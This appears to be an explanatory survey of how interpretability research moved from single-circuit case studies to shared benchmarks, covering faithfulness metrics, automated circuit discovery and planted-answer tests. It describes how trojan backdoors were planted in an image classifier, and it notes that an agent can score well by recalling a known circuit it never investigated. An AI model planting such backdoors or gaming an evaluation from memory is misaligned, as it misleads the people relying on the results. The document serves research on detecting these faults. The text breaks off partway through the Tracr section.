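# How interpretability research moved from individual case studies to shared benchmarks and leaderboards

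## What interpretability methods produce and what a benchmark adds

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network. Engineers design the learning procedure, but training sets the network's contents by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. Those numbers come without labels explaining what they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between what networks can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as networks grow.

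An interpretability method is a procedure that produces an explanation of what a trained network's internal parts represent or do. Around 2020, researchers typically produced a long study of one mechanism in one network and chose their own measures for judging it. By 2025, they could submit a method to a common test and compare its score with those of rival methods on a public website.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides reverse engineering a network into three steps: breaking it into components, describing what the components do, and checking whether the descriptions are right. Benchmarks belong to the third step, but they make little sense without some idea of what the first two produce.

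### A running example

The unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, completes such sentences, and called the task indirect object identification. The task remains in use, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons: the answer is a single token (a word or piece of a word), the names, places and objects are easy to vary, and the model gets some sentences wrong.

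GPT-2 small passes the sentence through twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which move information from one word's position to another's. The numbers the model computes at any internal point as it processes the sentence are its activations at that point, and they vary from sentence to sentence.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the original sentence but replaces one activation with its value from a counterfactual input. This could be an altered sentence in which Mary gives the apple, so the right answer is "John" instead of "Mary". If the output then moves towards "John", information that matters to the answer passes through that point. The result depends on how the sentence is altered. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which removes the clue to the answer, while swapping Mary's and John's roles makes the clue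 point to John.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that is thought to carry out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary-and-John task. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and comparing the output with the full model's. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two outputs match.

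A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property from activations. They could collect the activations at the last word of thousands of sentences, label each with the name of the giver, and test whether the probe identifies the giver in new sentences. Success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues therefore count most probing as correlational evidence that researchers should follow up with interventions such as patching.

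A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of features. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the rewritten one, z is the list of weights on the dictionary items, and λ sets how heavily to penalise large total weight. The hope is that each item will match one recognisable concept, such as "a name that has already appeared", although nothing in the formula rewards that directly.

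One method yields a wiring diagram, another an accuracy figure, and another a dictionary with thousands of entries, and researchers grew used to judging each by a different measure. Barez and colleagues note that SAE papers report reconstruction error and sparsity, while circuit papers report how much of the behaviour the circuit recovers, even though people use both kinds of result to steer what a model outputs. They also criticise hand-picked examples and missing comparisons with simpler methods. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on falsifiability, reproducibility and predictability. It finds that probing meets the reproducibility standard but SAEs do not, and that no family meets all three standards.

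### What a benchmark consists of

A benchmark fixes the data, models and scoring rules so that different methods can be compared. The Mary-and-John task is part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), entrants get 10,000 sentences for finding a circuit, another 10,000 for tuning their method, and 1,000 public test sentences for trying out the result. Every sentence comes with its counterfactual already chosen, so two teams' results cannot differ merely because they altered the sentence in different ways.

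Another 1,000 sentences form the private test set, which entrants never see. They upload their circuits, and the organisers' system scores them. The private sentences contain names and objects that appear in neither the public training data nor the public test data, so a circuit that works only for familiar names will lose points.

The metric turns each entry into a number. MIB starts from this definition of faithfulness:

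f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures how far the model favours one name over the other, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else patched, and ∅ is the network with all its components patched. Suppose the full model favours "Mary" by 4 points, the fully patched model favours "John" by 4, and the circuit alone favours "Mary" by 2. Then f is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. A circuit that behaves exactly like the full model gets 1. The score can exceed 1 because GPT-2 small contains heads that push against the correct name, and a circuit without them favours "Mary" more strongly than the whole model does. Whether such a circuit is better depends on whether the aim is to find what helps the model succeed or to describe what it does.

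How well GPT-2 small performs the task depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues found that the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, but the average probability of the right name was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only when no other word is more probable. Much of the value of a benchmark is that it makes such choices once for everyone, though a poor choice then affects everyone who uses it.

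A score also needs a baseline, a simple or established method whose result it can be compared with. One of MIB's scores measures the distance between a circuit and the full model, with 0 being perfect. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, randomly chosen components score 0.75 and the best entries score 0.02. Without the random baseline, a reader could not tell whether 0.3 was good. Baselines also guard against methods that give plausible explanations even of untrained networks. BlackboxNLP (2026), a yearly workshop on the analysis of language-processing networks, cites work in which probes, SAEs and causal analyses did so.

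Results usually appear on a leaderboard, a public ranking of submissions. A standing leaderboard has no closing date, whereas a shared task is a competition with a timetable, in which several teams work on one benchmark and the organisers publish the results. The two can share infrastructure, as they did in 2025 when BlackboxNLP built a shared task on MIB. The call for entries, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), went out on 14 May, with results due on 1 August and written reports of up to four pages due a week later. Teams could submit at most twice a week, a common precaution against learning the private test set by trial and error. Four teams entered ten methods. Arad and colleagues then described what each team had done and which ideas seemed to help, which scores alone don't show. The leaderboard stayed open to new entrants.

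### What a score can rank

Language-understanding suites rank models by how many questions from a shared set they answer correctly. The best known is GLUE, which appeared in 2018. On the Mary-and-John sentence, a model would earn a point for answering "Mary" regardless of how it arrived at that answer.

Probing suites rank representations, meaning the activations of different models or of different layers in one model, by how accurately a probe can predict a property from them. The property and the type of probe stay the same throughout. For example, a suite might compare how accurately a probe can predict who gave the apple from each layer of GPT-2 small.

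The interpretability benchmarks of 2023 to 2026 rank methods by comparing different explanations of the same model. For example, two procedures each propose a circuit for the Mary-and-John task, and the benchmark scores the circuits. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest in which entrants receive a mathematical problem and a model that solves it, and must predict whether the model would still succeed on altered versions of the problem. The leaderboard ranks the methods used to make these predictions, not the models.

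Ranking methods is the hardest of these jobs because the correct explanation is usually unknown. Anyone who reads English can confirm that "Mary" is right, and a linguist can label parts of speech for a probing suite, but nobody knows beforehand which components of GPT-2 small produce "Mary". A sensible guess about the algorithm can also be wrong. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock-like scale using Fourier transforms, where people would use ordinary carrying. Researchers understood the network's strategy only in retrospect. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) names the lack of ground truth (a correct explanation known independently of the method being tested) as a main obstacle to evaluation.

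Benchmark designers have found ways around the problem, but each has a drawback. The most common is to use a proxy metric, which is easy to compute and stands in for the quality they actually want to measure. Faithfulness is one such metric, but the whole network, treated as a circuit of itself, gets a perfect score of 1 and explains nothing. MIB therefore scores circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. This excludes the whole network as an answer, though a small, faithful circuit may still not describe the computation correctly.

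Designers can also fine-tune models to follow known decision rules, as *Pando* (2026) describes, so that researchers can check an explanation against the rule itself. *Pando* concedes that this gives up some realism, but argues that failure is still informative because a method that struggles in a simplified setting is unlikely to work in a harder one. Success in the simplified setting is much weaker evidence that a method will work on networks that learned their own rules.

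Štefánik and colleagues instead score predictions about behaviour, which anyone can verify by running the model. In their preliminary trials, a probe reached 58.4% accuracy (±7.5 points), where guessing would give 50%. A classifier that used signs of the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69.2%. The rules also let entrants use token probabilities and other statistics that don't require looking inside the network, so an entry could win by predicting well while explaining very little about the model.

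### From 2018 to 2026

The earliest past workshop that BlackboxNLP (2025) lists took place in 2018, during what Barez and colleagues consider the high period of probing, 2016–2019. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues set out the "Circuits" programme, which treated networks as assemblies of understandable parts, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues applied this approach to a natural language task. Automated searches for circuits followed in 2023. By mid-2024 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Two benchmarks for methods also appeared that year: RAVEL, on separating related facts inside a model, and InterpBench, on recovering planted algorithms. MIB, its shared task, and SAEBench, a test suite for SAEs, appeared in 2025. In 2026 BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) announced a special track on reproducibility, and Štefánik and colleagues proposed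 their competition for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

Two claims about this history need testing. The first is that common standards sped up progress, which Arad and colleagues gave as the purpose of their shared task. If so, methods should have improved faster once researchers could compare them, producing better explanations as well as higher scores. The second is that common standards narrowed the range of methods in use. A benchmark can score only what fits its submission format. MIB's circuit track accepts a list of components or a set of importance scores for them, so a researcher cannot submit a written account of an algorithm. If such formats influence what researchers work on, the variety of methods should have shrunk as leaderboards spread.

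## Case studies of single circuits and how each judged itself

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, who launched the circuits programme, wrote in *Zoom In* (2020) that interpretability had no agreed objects of study, methods or standards of evaluation. Researchers from deep learning tended to want a benchmark, while others wanted to try methods out on human users. Olah and colleagues suggested borrowing from natural science instead, by treating a network like an organism and making claims about small parts of it that experiments could prove wrong. For example, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights (the strengths of its connections) change. Olah and colleagues admitted that such claims cover far less than a claim about the whole model's behaviour.

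### Curves, copying and clock arithmetic

Olah and colleagues took their main example from InceptionV1, an image classification network. Some of its neurons seemed to detect curves at particular angles, and the researchers gave seven arguments for this reading. Images generated to excite the neurons as much as possible contained curves, and so did the photographs that excited them most. Drawn curves also excited them, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. The weights leading into each neuron formed a curve-shaped pattern, and the neurons that used its output detected things like circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set weights by hand to build artificial curve neurons, which behaved much like the real ones. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues later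 published that comparison over a range of radii and angles in *Curve Circuits* (2021).

Olah and colleagues set no threshold for any of the seven arguments to meet. They thought the arguments together met the standards of neuroscience, as they understood those standards. By their own account, they had only anecdotal evidence that the same features form in different networks.

*Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article by the same group, shows how much could depend on the choice of measure. It concentrates on one neuron, which fires in about 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata, one of the authors, sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. Strong activations reliably went with curves, but they were rare, and most of the images classed as curves seemed to produce a weak activation or none. The authors left out a precision-recall curve, a standard chart for judging a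 detector, because they expected labelling errors to dominate the recall figure (the share of all curves that the neuron catches). They instead weighted the images by how strongly the neuron fired, and on that measure curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. Their reasons are sensible and openly stated, but a sceptic might have preferred the precision-recall curve.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) made the much broader claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a language model's ability to predict later words better by using earlier ones. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to be predicted next. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it makes "ley" more likely. Olsson and colleagues measured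 in-context learning by subtracting the average prediction error at the 50th token from the average error at the 500th. They called these positions somewhat arbitrary, but reported that other choices led to the same conclusions.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads appeared at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed too. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. In a table grading their own evidence, the researchers rated it strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, but medium and correlational for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. They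 wanted to make it normal to publish such inconclusive evidence.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a later causal test in somewhat larger models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On artificial sequences of tokens, disabling every induction head reduced the two smaller models to chance, while the largest did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference. This is good evidence that the heads matter for that task, but an artificial task can't show that they account for most in-context learning in ordinary text.

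The most exact case study was of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind GPT-2 and most later language models) on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers. It soon got the training pairs right but solved the remaining pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump called grokking.

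Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's algorithm from its weights. The network represents each input a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which places it on a circle, and does the same for b. The frequency w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. Standard trigonometric identities then give cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and the network scores every possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One frequency isn't enough to pick out the answer reliably. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, and only the correct answer does well on all of them.

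Because the explanation was a formula, the researchers could substitute it for parts of the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores and had a lower prediction error than the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the error significantly, while removing all the others reduced it by 70%. The researchers also used the formula to examine earlier stages of training, and found that the circuit had formed between roughly passes 1,400 and 9,400. The jump in performance came later, as the network lost its memorised answers.

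The study took a lot of manual work, and its measures apply only to this kind of network and task. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when a jump would happen. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues still named grokking as the setting where researchers had demonstrated such measures most completely. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) cites Zhong and colleagues' finding that transformers learn modular addition using one of two algorithms, called "Clock" and "Pizza". A nearly complete explanation of one network may therefore be wrong about another that gives the same answers.

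In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model gives a number above 17. They measured the total probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones. For patching, they used sentences that did not favour any particular ending. They concluded that some attention heads pick up the starting year and that later MLP layers (the layers between the attention layers, which process each position separately) raise the scores of larger numbers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the study.

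### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues went furthest in testing their explanation, in their study of the Mary-and-John task. They started with a simple procedure for the task: find all the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining name. They then looked for heads in GPT-2 small that carry out these steps.

Wang and colleagues mainly used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the direct route from the head to the final scores, whereas ordinary activation patching replaces it for every later part of the model. This separates a head's direct influence from its influence through other heads. They took the replacement activations from their three-name sentences and worked backwards from the output.

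Wang and colleagues patched each head's direct route to the output and found three heads in the last few layers that strongly favoured "Mary", which they called Name Mover Heads. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that the heads copied names in general, the researchers simulated a head attending to a single name and recorded the words it promoted. The name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads, made the names they attended to less likely. The researchers speculated that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

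The researchers then used path patching to find out why the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary", and it pointed to four heads in the middle layers. Patching all four made the Name Mover Heads attend more to "John", the subject of the sentence, so the researchers named these four S-Inhibition Heads. They attend mainly to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, which they get from two other kinds of head. Duplicate Token Heads attend from the second "John" back to the first. Induction Heads attend to the word after the first "John", using information from Previous Token Heads, which copy information from each word to the next.

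To confirm that the repeated name's position mattered rather than the name itself, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads with outputs from other sentences. When the repeated name was in a different position in those sentences, performance dropped at least 88% as much as it did from patching the S-Inhibition Heads themselves. When the name was different but in the same positions, the drop was under 8% as large.

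"Interpretability in the Wild" reports a surprisingly small drop in performance, only 5%, when all three Name Mover Heads were disabled, because other heads took over. The researchers added eight of these Backup Name Mover Heads to the circuit, which brought the number of head types to seven. The result also made them doubt that matching the model's performance was a sufficient test of a circuit.

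Wang and colleagues set three criteria. Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F the average amount by which the right name's score exceeds the wrong name's. These are raw output scores, before the model converts them into probabilities.

A circuit C is faithful to the full model M if the difference in their performance, |F(M) − F(C)|, is small. The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit scored 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

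Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike when the same parts are missing from both. For every set K of the circuit's components,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K is the circuit without K. Imagine a model with two identical mechanisms, either of which can do the job. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful, but disabling that mechanism ruins the circuit and leaves the model working. There were too many possible sets to try them all. Sets chosen at random, and sets made up of all the heads of one type, gave small differences. A search designed to find the worst case gave a difference of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

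Minimality requires every component v to matter in at least one situation. For each v, there should be some set K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. Every component passed, although the smallest effects were only about 1% of the model's original score.

Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit without the backup and negative heads. They called its faithfulness gap of 0.1 comparable to the full circuit's 0.46, but it is smaller, so faithfulness alone would have favoured the cruder circuit. The cruder circuit did worse on completeness when random sets of heads or whole types of head were removed, but both circuits did about equally badly in the worst-case search. The three criteria therefore supported the fuller explanation without establishing it, and Wang and colleagues presented the results in much the same way. They added that they had not studied the MLP layers,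 even though the model fails at the task when all of them after the first are disabled.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test that did not depend on their own criteria. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, then repeating both names should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small favoured the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. The explanation had led to a successful prediction about new inputs, though the researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

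### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, where Wang and colleagues did this work, also produced an early attempt at a test for any explanation of this kind. Lawrence Chan and colleagues published the method, causal scrubbing, in 2022. The researcher first writes down what each part of the model is supposed to respond to. An algorithm then replaces each part's activations with ones from other inputs, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if the explanation is right.

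Suppose a Duplicate Token Head passes on only the position of the first "John". Causal scrubbing can then replace the head's output with its output from a sentence about Paul and Anna, with the repeated name in the same place, and the model should still answer "Mary". If the model's performance falls, the explanation is incomplete. Wang and colleagues' position experiment used this reasoning to test one link in their circuit. Causal scrubbing tests every link at once and measures how much of the performance remains.

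Causal scrubbing can be impractical because it treats every route from input to output separately, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes it as rigorous but often intractable and leaves it out of its experiments. A wrong explanation can also pass the test if its errors cancel out on average. Scrubbing scores would not show whether one team's method was better than another's, because each team would still choose its own model, task and sentences.

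### Hand-made circuits as an answer key

Comparison between methods began when researchers automated part of the work. Conmy and colleagues noticed that the circuit studies followed a similar routine. Researchers chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided which parts of the model to treat as units, and patched repeatedly until only the important connections were left. Their method, Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), does the patching. Starting with the whole network, it works from the output towards the input. At each connection, it swaps in the activation from a counterfactual input and checks how much the model's predictions change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection.

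Conmy and colleagues checked the results against published circuits that researchers had found by hand. A method was supposed to find every connection in the published circuit and leave out the rest. They compared ACDC with two methods adapted from earlier work on five tasks, including the Mary-and-John and greater-than tasks. Subnetwork Probing learns which components it can switch off, and Head Importance Score for Pruning ranks components by estimated importance. One ACDC run on the greater-than task kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections. Hanna and colleagues had already found all 68 by hand, and they included all five types of component in the hand-made circuit.

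Within about a year of the original paper, the indirect-object circuit had become one item in a test. It has been used this way for so long that its origins have become unclear. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* says the task was introduced as "a tractable benchmark", but Wang and colleagues said they chose it because it is linguistically meaningful and a simple algorithm can solve it.

Scoring automatic methods against human-found circuits is circular. The researchers found those circuits by patching, with a metric and counterfactual inputs they chose, and the circuits did not meet all of their criteria. An automatic method that also relies on patching loses points for finding a real connection the researchers missed and gains points for repeating their mistakes. Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the human circuits probably contained unnecessary connections and lacked some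 important ones, which limited what the scores could show. The Mary-and-John circuit alone had 1,041 connections in their version.

Agreement is still some evidence for the published circuit, since ACDC recovered much of it without using the published answer. But ACDC tended to miss the Negative Name Mover Heads, because it keeps whatever helps a single metric and these heads hurt performance on the task. With a metric that compared the model's whole set of predictions, ACDC recovered them only at very low thresholds.

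Conmy and colleagues partly avoided this problem by adding a measure that didn't treat a human-identified circuit as the correct answer. On a task involving induction, they compared how closely circuits of different sizes reproduced the model's predictions, and ACDC did slightly better than two older methods. They also ran the methods on reset networks, which lacked the trained model's ability. Under some settings, the older methods could still produce circuits that seemed good, which suggests that they tend to find circuits that don't exist.

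Once a circuit is well known, an AI agent asked to discover it could remember the answer instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a reply in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, explains its main types of head and gives the positions of some of them, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic rather than Redwood Research. A good score on this circuit would therefore be weak evidence that an agent could investigate a circuit nobody has described.

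### How stable the scores were

The circularity matters more because faithfulness is not a dependable measure of a circuit's quality. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found seven different ways of disabling components. The studies differed in whether they disabled whole components or the connections between them, whether they replaced activations with an average or with values from another sentence, and whether they did this at every word position or only at certain words. Miller and colleagues then varied these choices for the indirect-object circuit while keeping the circuit the same.

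| Change in the test | Effect on the circuit's faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Disable connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Disable heads at every word position, not only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Use more sentences to calculate the average | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence before averaging | Much higher |

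Wang and colleagues' score of 87% came from one combination of measurement choices, and other combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that best matched their hypothesis, which disabled connections at particular word positions, had a median well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that these scores would have made Wang's team much less confident and might have led them to a different circuit.

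The last row of the table shows how the order of averaging and dividing can change the result. Suppose the full model favours the right name by 4 points in one sentence and by 0.5 in another, while the circuit favours it by 3 and 1. Averaging the points first gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. When the full model barely favours either name, the percentage can become very large, and Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even without these extremes, scores varied widely between sentences, so the circuit often failed to match the model on individual examples although it matched it on average.

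In later papers, researchers interpreted faithfulness scores loosely. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies sentences that are ambiguous until their later words, and reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70m. A circuit in a Gemma model scored 0.07, and another scored 0.23, roughly in line with earlier published values. The scores slowly approached 1 as the circuits grew, so the paper concludes that the 0.07 circuit needed many more features.

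Miller and colleagues traced part of the trouble to differences in what each test measures. Two of Conmy and colleagues' five tasks used tiny transformers compiled from a written program, so the algorithm was known. In one, a connection carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with the value from another input changes nothing, which makes the connection seem unnecessary, while replacing it with zero destroys the information and makes the connection seem essential. Conmy and colleagues had included such connections in the correct answer, but their methods searched by substituting values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement to define the correct circuit and to search for it, and let all three methods work on connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly.

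The methods had lost points because they searched for a different kind of circuit from the one in the answer key. Miller and colleagues concluded that a set of sentences has no single best circuit until someone specifies how to disable the rest of the model. For the Mary-and-John task, setting activations to zero tests for everything the model needs, including whatever makes it output a name at all. Replacing them with an average over similar sentences tests only for what the model uses to choose between names. A common benchmark can make scores comparable by settling on one procedure, but that choice also determines which kind of circuit every method is scored on finding.

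### Casper's call for benchmarks and the case for exploration

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, argued in February 2023 that interpretability lacked clear and consistent ways to evaluate its methods, and wrote that meaningful benchmarks were "almost nonexistent". He looked at the four papers accepted at NeurIPS 2021 with "interpretability" in the title and judged the evaluation weak in all of them. One showed its method's images beside those of other methods and declared its own obviously better. Another's only experiments measured running time on decision trees.

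Casper argued that authors who design their own evaluation can pick whichever measure makes their method look good. Judging methods by intuition favours those that explain simple mechanisms, and hand-picked examples show only a method's best performance. Casper wanted to test methods on useful tasks: predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs, changing its behaviour by editing it, or replacing it with something simpler.

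Four papers are a tiny sample from a field with thousands, and none was a circuit study. The circuit studies partly met Casper's standard. Wang and colleagues predicted which new sentences would mislead GPT-2 small, Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt the curve neurons by hand, and Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of a network with a formula. But each team devised its test for its own explanation, and nobody tried a competing method on the same task, so readers could judge whether an explanation was plausible but not whether another method would have found a better one or found the same one faster.

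Defenders of the case studies thought comparison could wait. Wang and colleagues likened their circuit to a model organism in biology, a species that researchers study closely because the findings often apply to other species. Olah and colleagues pointed out that microscopes languished for about fifty years before Robert Hooke published drawings of what he saw through them. The discovery of cells, they added, was a qualitative result. The backup heads partly support this argument, because a team found them without looking for them, while investigating an odd result. The negative heads are a stronger example, since a contest based only on task performance would have rewarded methods for leaving them out.

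In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) hoped that the field would continue in its "creative, chaotic way" and credited the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. But Potts could not name a comparable success in AI safety, and advised researchers to study problems that matter in themselves instead of toy problems.

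In an interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety research, Casper said that exploratory work could be very valuable, but only indirectly, and that nobody could tell how valuable until someone applied the results. Casper wanted a mixture of exploratory and applied work and thought that safety-minded researchers had leaned too far towards basic understanding. Benchmarks, in Casper's view, would give at least a rough signal of the field's progress. Casper and colleagues had just built one, in which they hid faults called trojans in an image classifier and measured how often each tool helped people identify them.

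## Tests in which the right answer was planted in advance

Researchers can avoid the uncertainty of hand-made answer keys by planting a fault or mechanism in a network and checking which methods recover it.

### Trojans in an image classifier

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted twelve trojans in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. A trojan is a deliberate fault that makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the image. Four of the triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog" when pasted anywhere in a photograph. Another four were visual styles, so that any photograph redrawn with the texture of elephant skin was labelled "ice cream". The rest were ordinary objects already in the scene, such as a fork, which produced the answer "cicada".

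The researchers planted the trojans by retraining the network on data that included a small number of altered or mislabelled images. Its accuracy on normal images fell by 2.9 percentage points. The patch and style triggers worked at least 82% of the time, and the object triggers worked between 31% and 43% of the time.

A normal test set would not expose these faults unless it contained the triggers. Casper and colleagues therefore concentrated on feature synthesis, which generates images that push the network towards a chosen answer. If images generated for "cicada" look like forks, a person can infer that a fork is the trigger. The researchers tested seven existing methods and two of their own. Each method supplied its ten best images for each trojan, and 100 people tried to pick the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

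The best single method identified 47% of the triggers on average. Showing people the images from all nine methods raised this to 49%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Averaging the published scores within each type of trigger shows how uneven the results were:

| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries (adjusts an image generator's input until its patches fool the network) | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
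| The same idea, but retraining the generator | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE (searches for natural images that act like those patches) | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Best version of feature visualisation (draws what most excites a neuron) | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| TABOR (a trojan detector from security research) | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Images from all nine methods | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The method with the best average was not the best for patches or for styles. Results for individual trojans varied even more. With the retrained generator, everyone identified the sandwich trigger but only 1% identified the fork trigger. Casper and colleagues concluded that people looking for unknown faults should use several tools.

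They also tried replacing the human judges with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. An automatic benchmark would have been cheaper, but CLIP's confidence in the right answer was lowest, at 6%, for images from the method that had helped people most, so it would have ranked that method last.

The researchers separately tested 16 saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network's answer. Even when the trigger was visible in the image, most struggled to beat a simple edge detector.

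The benchmark then became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Under the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants had from September 2023 to March 2024 to beat the 49% record, for a prize of $4,000 and co-authorship of the final report. They submitted ten images or captions for each trojan, along with their code, and the organisers surveyed another 100 people.

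*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes four entries. Yun's team set a new record with an improved version of the retrained generator that also used differences between the trojaned network's predictions and a clean network's. Moore's team came second by turning rough reconstructions of the trigger into text and then into realistic pictures. Angus Nicolson came third with TextCAVs, which produces words instead of images, listing the concepts that affect the trojaned network more than a clean one. Tagade and Rumbelow came fourth with images made by optimising pixels directly.

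In a second challenge, entrants had to find four secret object triggers by any means. Yun's team and Nicolson each found all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Nicolson's method was third at helping survey participants but joint first when Nicolson used it. The other two teams found three each, and a fifth entrant, Nguyen, found one using SNAFUE. For the trojan that produced "punching bag", Nguyen guessed boxing gloves instead of a potted plant. The network may well associate boxing gloves with punching bags, in which case SNAFUE found a real association but got no credit for it.

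Style triggers remained unsolved. Casper and colleagues thought that current methods might be unable to interpret them, or that survey participants might be unable to recognise them. The competition is still modest evidence that common tests speed up progress, because outsiders improved on a method from the original study within six months. Finding real faults is probably harder, since trojans tend to create unusually strong associations and people debugging a real network don't have eight options to choose from.

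### Programs turned into transformers

Casper's team knew which trigger caused each wrong answer but not how the network computed that answer, so researchers could not use their benchmark to check a proposed circuit. They needed networks whose internal workings they already knew.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that converts a program into the weights of a transformer, with no training. The programs are written in RASP, a small language designed to match the parts of a transformer. Operations that act on each position separately become MLP layers, and operations that gather values from other positions become attention heads.

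One example program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The program marks each letter with 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position. Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, with a node for each operation.
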